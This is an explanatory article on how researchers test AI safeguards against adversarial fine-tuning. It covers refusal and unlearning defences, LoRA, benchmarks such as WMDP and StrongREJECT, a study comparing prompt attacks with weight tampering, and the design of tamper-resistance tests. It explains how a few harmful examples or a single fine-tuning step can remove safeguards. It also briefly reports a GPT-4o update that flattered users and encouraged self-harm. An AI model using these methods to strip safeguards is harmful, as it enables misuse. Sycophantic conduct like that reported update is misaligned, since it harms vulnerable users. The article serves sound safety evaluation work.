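# Testing AI safeguards against hundreds of steps of adversarial fine-tuning

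## What is a safeguard in a model's weights, and how can fine-tuning remove it?

In adversarial fine-tuning, an attacker trains an AI model further on data picked to bring back harmful behaviour or knowledge. Researchers use it to test safeguards, the features that developers build into a model to stop it giving harmful help. They fine-tune the model for a set number of training steps, often several hundred and sometimes thousands, then measure how much of the safeguard still works. The models are mostly large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

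### Weights, and what surrounds them

A language model consists of a fixed series of mathematical operations and a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over billions or trillions of tokens until the model predicts text well. Everything the model can do afterwards, from using French grammar to refusing a request for bomb-making instructions, depends on these weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Much of the research on removing safeguards uses models with seven or eight billion, because training them repeatedly takes relatively little compute.

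Many of the best-known commercial models are closed. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through the developer's own chatbot or programming interface, which lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw it and see who uses it for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change, and nobody can recall it.

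A closed model therefore has protections outside its weights as well as inside them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, separate "system-level" defences, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers, from "model-level" defences, which alter the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that whoever serves a closed model controls all access to it and can enforce rules of use. These outside protections don't bind someone who downloads a model's weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but someone running the model on their own machine can leave the filter off.

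Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to fix. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, learned that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The only safeguards such a model has are those in its weights.

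### Three ways to build a safeguard in

The most common safeguard is refusal. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples of harmful requests and proper refusals, or has people rate its answers and rewards the ones they prefer. Meta built the guardrails in Llama-2-7b-Chat this way. The model learns to recognise and decline harmful requests, but its weights may still contain the information needed to answer them.

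Knowledge-removal safeguards aim to remove hazardous information from the model itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called CUT, which works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it reads. CUT pushes the activations away from their usual values on hazardous text and keeps them close to the original model's on harmless text. Researchers hope that even if someone persuades the model not to refuse, it will have no useful hazardous information to give. They usually call this approach unlearning, whether or not it actually removes the knowledge.

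A developer can also leave the dangerous text out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. This method is expensive because it requires training a model from scratch, and it cannot help a model that already exists.

### One step of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from finished weights and uses far less data. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target response. The training software scores the model with a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the target response a high probability and large when it does not. In the form that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, use, the loss is the sum, over the examples, of

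−log p(target response | prompt; weights).

One step then goes as follows. The software draws a small batch of examples and computes the loss on them. It works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves every weight a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.0001. After one training step, the weight is 0.4998. Changing a single weight by that amount has no noticeable effect, but the step changes billions of weights at once, all in directions that lower the loss, and the next step starts from the updated weights.

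The rule works the same way whether or not the target is a good one. A developer can use refusals as targets to make them more likely, and an attacker can do the same with compliant answers to harmful requests. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, the attacker's training makes refusals less likely. Qi and colleagues found that 100 harmful examples or fewer largely removed the safeguards of both Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though developers had used thousands or millions of data points for safety training. The tampered models also complied with harmful requests unlike any in the attack data.

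One explanation for this comes from 2023 work by Jain and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. According to this explanation, fine-tuning seldom changes what a model can do. Instead, it adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, which a little more fine-tuning can remove. If that is right, a refusal safeguard is fragile because the model already has the dangerous knowledge and the attacker doesn't need to teach it. If a model never saw the dangerous material, the attacker has to supply that knowledge.

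### The settings of an attack

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data and can weaken safeguards by accident. It uses typical settings, with a standard data set of 1,000 examples, a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The main comparison runs for 300 steps at four examples a step, for a total of 1,200 examples, or a little more than one pass through the data. The longer runs of 1,000 steps make four passes.

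Each setting changes what a step does. A bigger batch averages the gradient over more examples, which makes its direction more reliable but requires more computation per step, so 300 steps in one study may be far more training than 300 in another. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. If it is too low, the safeguard hardly changes within the steps allowed, and if it is too high, the model loses its ability to use language along with its refusals. A learning-rate schedule commonly raises the rate from near zero over the first steps (the warm-up) and lowers it again towards the end. Most training software also replaces the plain rule above with an optimizer such as AdamW, which uses the gradients of earlier steps to adjust how far each weight moves.

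An attack configuration is one full set of these choices, together with the data and the number of steps. A safeguard that holds against one configuration may fail against another. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) therefore tested their models against up to 26 configurations, most with 500 steps.

Attackers also choose which numbers to train. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and for a large model that takes a great deal of memory, because the software must keep several extra numbers for each weight it trains. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The model then runs on the sum:

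W = W₀ + BA.

B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged before the first training step. LoRA trains far fewer weights because B and A are thin. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. If B has two columns and A has two rows, the pair holds 49,152, and Hu and colleagues found that a width of one or two could be enough. For GPT-3 as a whole, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The add-on fits in a file of about 35 megabytes, and its owner can merge it into the original weights afterwards, which leaves a model of the same size and speed as before. Hu and colleagues wanted to let people customise models with fewer resources, and an attacker can use LoRA to make the same savings.

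### Who can tamper

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, changes the input and leaves the model's weights as they were. The attacker might reword a request, wrap it in a story or translate it into a rare language. Tampering, as defined in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), modifies the model's weights or internal representations, and includes accidental damage as well as malicious attacks. After a successful tampering attack, the attacker no longer needs a clever prompt because the altered model answers plainly worded harmful requests.

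*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) lists the kinds of models for which the removal of safeguards through fine-tuning matters: open models, models with a fine-tuning service, and models whose weights may leak.

Attackers have the most freedom when a model's weights are open. They can choose any data, settings and number of steps, nobody monitors them, and they can try again after every failure. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this laborious. If they are right, a test has to measure how much work an attacker must do to remove a safeguard, and a pass or fail result alone is of little use.

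Customers of a fine-tuning service have much less freedom. They upload data, and the company trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data. Training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, still made the model respond to nearly any harmful instruction. A company can screen uploads for harmful content, but a second set of ten examples, with nothing openly toxic in it, also broke the safeguards. OpenAI is now phasing out the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start, and remaining customers will be unable to begin new jobs from January 6, 2027.

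A thief who copies a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who has an open model's weights. The developer's filters and account checks run on its own servers, so the only safeguards left are those in the weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, popular data sets of everyday instructions, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after a deliberate attack. A firm that adapts a model for a school chatbot could weaken its safeguards this way without noticing.

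### How researchers score the result

Four measures recur in this research. Two of them concern harmful answers, one concerns dangerous knowledge and one concerns general ability.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues, measures knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions; Tamirisa and colleagues used a set of 3,668. The questions leave out truly hazardous information and cover related knowledge, such as what an expert would need to know first. A model that scores near 25% therefore probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows in order to help.

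Tamirisa and colleagues' results for RMU, an unlearning method they credit to Li and colleagues, illustrate the measure. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions without any safeguard and 31.2% after unlearning, which is close to guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, its average score rose back to 64.9%, so testing only before the attacks would have made the safeguard look successful.

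HarmBench measures whether a model will carry out harmful requests. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Its main metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to produce the harmful behaviour, as judged by a separate classifier. Rates from different papers are not always comparable, because they can depend on the length of the answers and on the judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring methods, answer length alone could change the rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. *Safety Offset Learning* counts an attack as successful whenever its refusal detector does not flag the answer, so nonsense answers also raise the rate.

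Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, took aim at exactly that. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts and a grader, itself a language model, that marks each answer from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer with 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness becomes 0.75 and 0.5, and scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale. The StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.012 on average, and HarmBench's classifier by 0.013. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of the prompts within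 an hour, so a high score is evidence that the model is willing and coherent, but only weak evidence that it has rare expertise.

An attack can also ruin a model's general abilities, so the last measure tests those. MMLU, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and random guessing again scores 25%. Researchers compare the model's scores before and after adding a safeguard, and before and after an attack. A large drop means that the model has lost general ability along with its dangerous knowledge or its refusals.

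MMLU may not measure "general ability" well. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) tested its questions statistically and found that they are not interchangeable measures of a single ability. It also cites earlier evidence that they reward recall far more than reasoning. If an attack damaged a model's reasoning but not its recall, MMLU could fail to detect the damage. Hossain and colleagues use MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, and their results are somewhat reassuring about that version. When tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, scores for coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

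## Why do tests with prompts understate the risk once weights can be changed?

In most safety tests of language models, testers, or programs they run, give a model many prompts, score the answers with a tool such as HarmBench, and report how often the model gave harmful help. If none of the answers are harmful, the testers know only that those particular prompts didn't work.

Che, Casper and colleagues put this in terms of bounds in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The worst behaviour that testers find is a lower bound on the worst behaviour the model is capable of. Write h(x, w) for the harm in the answer that a model with weights w gives to a prompt x, and S for the set of prompts the testers tried. Then

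max of h(x, w) over x in S ≤ max of h(x, w) over all x.

Testers measure the left side but can't compute the right side, because there are too many prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of just 20 tokens.

The same problem appears at a practical scale in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, where an attacker submits altered versions of one request until a harmful answer comes back. With a limit of around 10,000 attempts, the researchers got harmful answers to most of their requests. The hardest requests still failed, and the researchers didn't have the computing power to continue. Nobody can tell from such a run whether those requests would succeed at 20,000 attempts or never.

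An attacker who holds the weights can choose w as well as x. If W is the set of all weights that the attacker can afford to reach by training, then

max of h(x, w) over all x ≤ max of h(x, w′) over all x and all w′ in W,

because the attacker can always leave the weights as they are. Trying more prompts brings testers closer to the worst case for the original weights, but it doesn't tell them anything about the altered ones. Even a proof that no prompt could get past a safeguard would leave open what happens after a few steps of fine-tuning. Developers have released open-weight models without checking this. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its attempts to break Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release mention no tampering.

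### How little training it takes

The gap between the two worst cases matters more because safeguards can be easy to train away. In 2023, Qi and colleagues broke those of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on only ten examples. They measured the damage with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

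Qi and colleagues' set of ten examples with no toxic content worked by training the model to put obedience first and to open every answer by agreeing. Ordinary instruction data did milder damage. They suggested that this damage may occur because new training overwrites the earlier safety training (catastrophic forgetting), or because training a model purely to be helpful conflicts with its training to be harmless.

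Neither reason explains why ten examples can outweigh safety training on thousands or millions. Some researchers have tried to explain this by studying which parts of the network fine-tuning changes, and others by studying which parts of the answer it changes.

### Abilities under a wrapper

The "wrapper" account comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They asked what happens inside a network when fine-tuning makes an ability disappear. The network might lose the ability, come to rely on a different one, or keep the ability and only learn a wrapper on top of it.

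Nobody knows exactly which abilities a large commercial model has, so researchers built small models whose abilities they did know. In the main experiment, they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) to count how often certain letters occur in a string, chiefly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could do this by learning to count *b*, or by counting *a* as before and adding one. When the original training had included hardly any counting of *b*, the fine-tuned model did well on strings with this pattern and badly on others, so it had apparently learned the shortcut. It had also stopped counting *a* correctly.

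The ability to count *a* was still there. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of it and made the model worse at its new task. A linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could still extract the count of *a*. Jain and colleagues also tried "reverse fine-tuning", or retraining the model on its old task. The model regained perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had started out counting *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When the original training had included plenty of both letters, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

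Jain and colleagues repeated the exercise with small language models that write children's stories. The models had learned to write plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop. Two of the three methods hardly suppressed the twists, so the third gives the cleanest comparison. It cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen a twist in its original training. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the model that had been trained to stop wrote twists in 44% or 56% of its stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% or 81%, compared with 44%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests samples of only 16 stories, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

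Jain and colleagues warned that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Their evidence is limited because the models are tiny compared with any that a developer would release, and the wrappers showed up most clearly at low learning rates. At the higher of their two rates, the old ability was sometimes harder to detect with the probe, so fine-tuning that moves the weights far enough may damage that ability. Some knowledge-removal methods are in effect attempts to cause such damage deliberately.

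### Refusals in the first few tokens

The other explanation is that safety training often concentrates its effect on the first few tokens of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, working mainly with Llama-2 and Google's Gemma models.

A language model writes each token in the light of the ones before it, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

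p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose that safety training makes a compliant opening very unlikely but barely changes the probability of each later word given the words before it. The complete harmful answer is then very unlikely, so the model looks safe. But if the answer starts with a few words of agreement, the rest follows with nearly the same probability as before the safety training. In a "prefill" attack, the attacker supplies those words. Fine-tuning has the same effect permanently by making compliant openings likely. The attacker has to change the model's behaviour at only a few positions, so a few examples can be enough. This would also explain why examples with no harmful content worked so well in 2023, since they taught the model to begin by agreeing.

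Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a modified training loss that keeps the model's behaviour at early token positions close to the original model's. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could apply this loss to every customer's job, but someone with the weights on their own machine would train with the ordinary loss.

Developers can also try to make refusal training reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Between token positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method, so standard DPO has some effect deep in the answer, though a weaker one. The staged models also resisted prefill attacks better. Greater depth should help most against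 attacks that tamper only with the opening. Fine-tuning on complete harmful answers trains the model at every position, so it could weaken deep suppression too, perhaps after more steps.

A model's activations can show that an answer is harmful even when the text shows no sign of refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly these activations separated harmful text from harmless text. A developer can use this signal to stop an answer partway through. But like any outside filter, this check does not stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

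### Eleven attacks on the same models

Che and colleagues compared prompts and tampering directly on 65 models. To make 64 of them, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model, and applied eight methods meant to remove its knowledge of dual-use biology. Each method trained the model on 1,600 passages of hazardous biology text and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages, which were included to preserve general ability. They saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each method's training. The 65th model was one that Tamirisa and colleagues had published.

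To compare the methods they defined an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − chance accuracy).

General ability here is a weighted average of three benchmarks. MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice, count for a quarter each, and MT-Bench, which requires long written answers, counts for half. A score of 1 means that the model can only guess at questions about hazardous biology but has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting, the best of the eight methods, cut WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96.

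Two of the five prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients to search for strings of tokens that change the model's answers. BEAST searches for such strings without gradients, PAIR has another language model write and revise the attack text, and the fifth attack is a handwritten prompt. The team also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but dropped both methods because they never worked.

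Six attacks tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one at the input and one at an inner layer. A third pruned the model by deleting the 15% of weights that seemed least important. The other three were benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, adversarial fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, and adversarial fine-tuning on biology papers that updated all the weights. Every attack had to work on the whole set of questions at once, because an attack fitted to a single question could force out the right letter without revealing anything about the model's knowledge.

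The table gives the best version of the model from each method. The three middle columns show accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Method | How it works | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on other text | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
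| RMU | Pushes activations on hazardous text off course | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | RMU, trained while an adversary disturbs the activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble random noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations on hazardous text in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
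| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Projects activations so as to hurt performance on hazardous text | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Someone who ran only the prompt attacks would conclude that most of these methods work. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by two percentage points under representation rerouting, and by only 14 under ELM, the method weakest against prompts. After tampering, the ELM model scored higher than the original model, and most of the others scored within a few points of the original. TAR was the exception, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently (it scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original), so Che and colleagues did not count TAR's resistance as a success.

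They report that all of this took at most 16 steps of fine-tuning and 128 examples, but their list of settings shows that four of the nine fine-tuning attacks ran for 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. The conclusion doesn't depend on those four. Another attack used a single step on a batch of 64 biology passages and raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those passages came from data that Li and colleagues had classified as non-hazardous. One step on harmless biology papers seems unlikely to have taught a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge was very probably still in the weights, which fits the wrapper account.

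Tampering also took little compute. GCG had to run the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times to build its attack strings, while each fine-tuning attack needed no more than 50 steps. The comparison is rough because the passages varied in length and a step can process many at once, but the difference is large.

### What the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the rise in WMDP accuracy that each of 11 attacks achieved against each of 65 models. This method looks for a few underlying dimensions along which the models vary. After weighting models by their unlearning scores, three dimensions captured 89% of the variation, whereas about 11 would be needed if the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses. The researchers call this a low-dimensional robustness subspace and take it as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

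That reading is plausible, but some of the 89% comes from similarities among the models and among the attacks. The models all descend from one original, and most are successive snapshots from eight training runs. Several of the attacks are also nearly duplicates, with the success rates of prompt attacks correlating with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlate less, both with prompt attacks and with each other, and the most important dimension mainly separates adversarial fine-tuning from all the other attacks. So fine-tuning seems to have an effect that prompt attacks don't.

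The next question was whether tampering results could predict the results of prompt attacks, which stood in for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. The figures below are the study's, as reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary. Correlation measures how closely a tampering attack's success tracks that of the best prompt attack across the 65 models. The last column compares the average strength of the tampering attack with that of the prompt attacks.

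| Tampering attack | Correlation with best prompt attack | Share of prompt attacks it beat | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the input activations | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Disturbing an inner layer | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (better of two) | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

No attack in the table is good both for predicting which models are most vulnerable to prompts and for estimating the overall risk. Pruning is the best predictor, but it is far weaker than the prompt attacks, so its raw score would badly understate the danger. Adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, which is why Che and colleagues say it gives a conservative estimate. However, its correlation with prompt attacks is slightly negative, so a tester can't use it to judge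 which of two models is more open to jailbreaks. One likely reason is that fine-tuning restored most models to about the same level, leaving little variation to correlate with anything.

These correlations are also less certain than they look, because the 65 snapshots are related and so don't count as independent observations. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

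Co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute also ran a prompt attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team. Adversarial fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, and pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with it, though less strongly than before. The team also predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under three other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the three raised the share of variation explained from 0.77 to 0.82, but didn't consistently improve predictions of the average result. For predicting results on a different biology test from the Institute, tampering results on WMDP added little to the plain WMDP score, except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. A tampering test may therefore help predict how a model will hold up against new attacks on the same task, but it is a poor guide to other tasks.

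Results for refusal safeguards were more mixed. Che and colleagues tested nine published variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with anything, and used the StrongREJECT grader to measure compliance. Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer beat the best of five prompt attacks on all eight refusing models. But with only nine models, they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the prompt attacks. They also tested Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Tampering success did correlate with Cascade's success but tended not to exceed it.

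### Can tampering tests vouch for a closed model?

Tampering tests are clearly useful for open-weight models because an attacker can do what the tester does. Customers of a closed model usually can't change its weights, but Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, argues that developers should run fine-tuning attacks on closed models too.

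Casper observes that, across several papers, fine-tuning on a few examples brings out a model's harmful abilities at least as well as any other known method, even when those abilities are hidden behind a secret trigger phrase. If a developer fine-tunes a closed model this way and the harmful ability does not appear, prompts should not bring it out either, because they are weaker. This includes prompts that nobody has thought of yet. The developer could build a safety case on this result, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. For an open-weight model, Casper claims only that surviving such attacks could support a case that the model is probably no worse than those already available.

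If fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, prompts will probably fail too, but successful fine-tuning shows only that the ability is in the weights, not whether any prompt can reach it. For example, a model protected by representation rerouting reached 66% after fine-tuning and 28% under the best of five prompt attacks. Behind a chatbot, such a model might be quite safe, or a cleverer jailbreak might bring it to 66%.

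The main objection to using tampering tests on closed models is that they may overstate what prompts can do. The inequalities at the start of the section don't answer this objection, because they show only that an attacker who can change the weights is at least as dangerous as one who can't. The harm from one particular set of altered weights may still not be close to the harm that prompts could get out of the original ones. Fine-tuning might reach knowledge that no input would ever activate, and a long enough run on hazardous data could teach the model things it never knew.

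Che and colleagues reply with an analogy from engineering, where builders design a structure to carry several times the expected load because they can't foresee every stress. A tester who knows only some of the possible jailbreaks similarly has good reason to prefer an estimate of risk that errs on the high side. The attacks Che and colleagues use are also short, which leaves little room for teaching the model new knowledge.

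The analogy is weaker than it looks because an engineer knows roughly how the test load compares with the real one, while nobody knows how fine-tuning attacks compare with future jailbreaks. In the table of knowledge-removal methods, the gap between the best tampering attack and the best prompt attack ranges from 7 points for TAR to 40 for GradDiff. Che and colleagues concede that the two kinds of attack may work through different mechanisms, and that it isn't yet clear how to turn such results into recommendations. All their models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the ratio could differ for a larger model.

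Fine-tuning sometimes fails to give a high estimate of what prompt attacks can do. On the original Llama model, with no knowledge removed, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Prompts also did better on the variant trained to comply with everything. These two results matter little to the argument, since neither model had the safeguard in question for fine-tuning to remove. A more serious problem is that Cascade, a prompt attack, generally did as well as fine-tuning or better. A longer fine-tuning run might well have beaten it, but whether the estimate is conservative then depends on the particular attack and amount of training, so a developer who stops at 16 steps can't assume that it is.

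A failed fine-tuning attack, like a failed prompt search, doesn't prove that a model is safe, because an attack with different data or a different learning rate might have succeeded. A safety case for a closed model would need to show that the model resists many well-chosen attacks and is still useful. When Casper gave the talk in April 2025, the best defenses could withstand something like dozens of fine-tuning examples.

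## How is a test over hundreds of fine-tuning steps designed?

Researchers have no standard procedure for testing a model against tampering. Casper and colleagues warn that without one, testers may miss dangerous abilities, and developers have an incentive to build superficial safeguards that pass the tests. Still, most testers who publish their work follow roughly the same stages. They decide what the attacker can do, choose their measures, put together a set of attacks, run them several times and report the results. A choice at any stage can make the same safeguard look strong or weak.

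### What a safeguard has to do to pass

Tamirisa and colleagues give a general definition. Let w be the weights of the released model, with its safeguard in place, and let a be an attack that turns them into altered weights a(w). The safeguard is tamper-resistant if

safety(a(w)) is high for a broad range of strong attacks a.

A test also has to check that

capability(w) is high,

where w is the model as released, before any attack.

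Without the second condition, a developer could pass by overwriting the weights with random noise. The resulting model would be useless, but it would score at chance on WMDP, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could hardly teach it biology from scratch. The second condition is not enough by itself, because any capable model with no safeguard meets it.

The definition puts no numbers on "high", "broad" or "strong", so each team has to choose its own. Choosing them is most of the work of designing a test.

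### What the attacker may do

Tamirisa and colleagues give their attacker full access to the weights and limited compute, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude prompt attacks and any attacker who could use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since such an attacker could train their own model without safeguards.

Limits like these are normal in security testing. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare them to the ratings for household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools, and buyers can see that from its terms. A claim about a model's safeguard should be just as specific about which changes to the weights it covers. Testers then have to search hard for attacks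 within those limits, because one successful attack refutes the claim.

The number of fine-tuning steps a test should allow depends on who might attack the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect the risk of misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. An attacker who already has the hardware for such a model has little reason to stop at 500 steps, so a test of a very large model should probably allow more.

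### Choosing the two measures

For a knowledge-removal safeguard, Tamirisa and colleagues define safety as the share of WMDP questions the model gets wrong, and capability as its accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the knowledge they wanted to remove. Excluding those subjects avoids penalising a safeguard for removing that knowledge, but it also means the capability score doesn't measure damage to ordinary biology. For a refusal safeguard, they define safety as one minus the attack success rate on HarmBench, and measure capability with MT-Bench.

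Researchers disagree about how to treat an attacked model's general capability. Tamirisa and colleagues admit that when their safeguard, TAR, kept hazardous knowledge low, the attacked model's general accuracy was low too. They consider this acceptable because a developer doesn't need to keep an attacker's model useful. They concede that an honest user whose fine-tuning data happens to include some restricted material could also end up with a poor model.

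Hossain and colleagues apply the same idea as a limit on capability loss, counting an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than 10% of its original value. They set this limit because, when they chose attack settings purely to maximise harmful answers, the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18%. The model scored as very harmful on the StrongREJECT scale, but it may no longer have been able to give anyone practical help.

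This kind of limit matters more for refusal tests than for knowledge tests. An attack that wrecks a model usually ruins its WMDP score too, so the attack counts as a failure even without the limit. But a wrecked model may still comply with every request, which a refusal test would count as a successful attack. The 10% figure is a matter of judgement. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, with large jumps for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. An attacker who wants help with one narrow task might accept an even bigger loss in the model's other abilities.

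### Building a set of attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues used 26 attack configurations in their biosecurity tests, with four choices of training data, four optimizers, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Testing every combination would take 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 configurations. They mostly started from one basic attack and changed one or two settings at a time, and 20 of the 26 configurations use the same collection of biology text. This is a sensible way to save computing, but it can miss a weakness that appears only when several settings change together.

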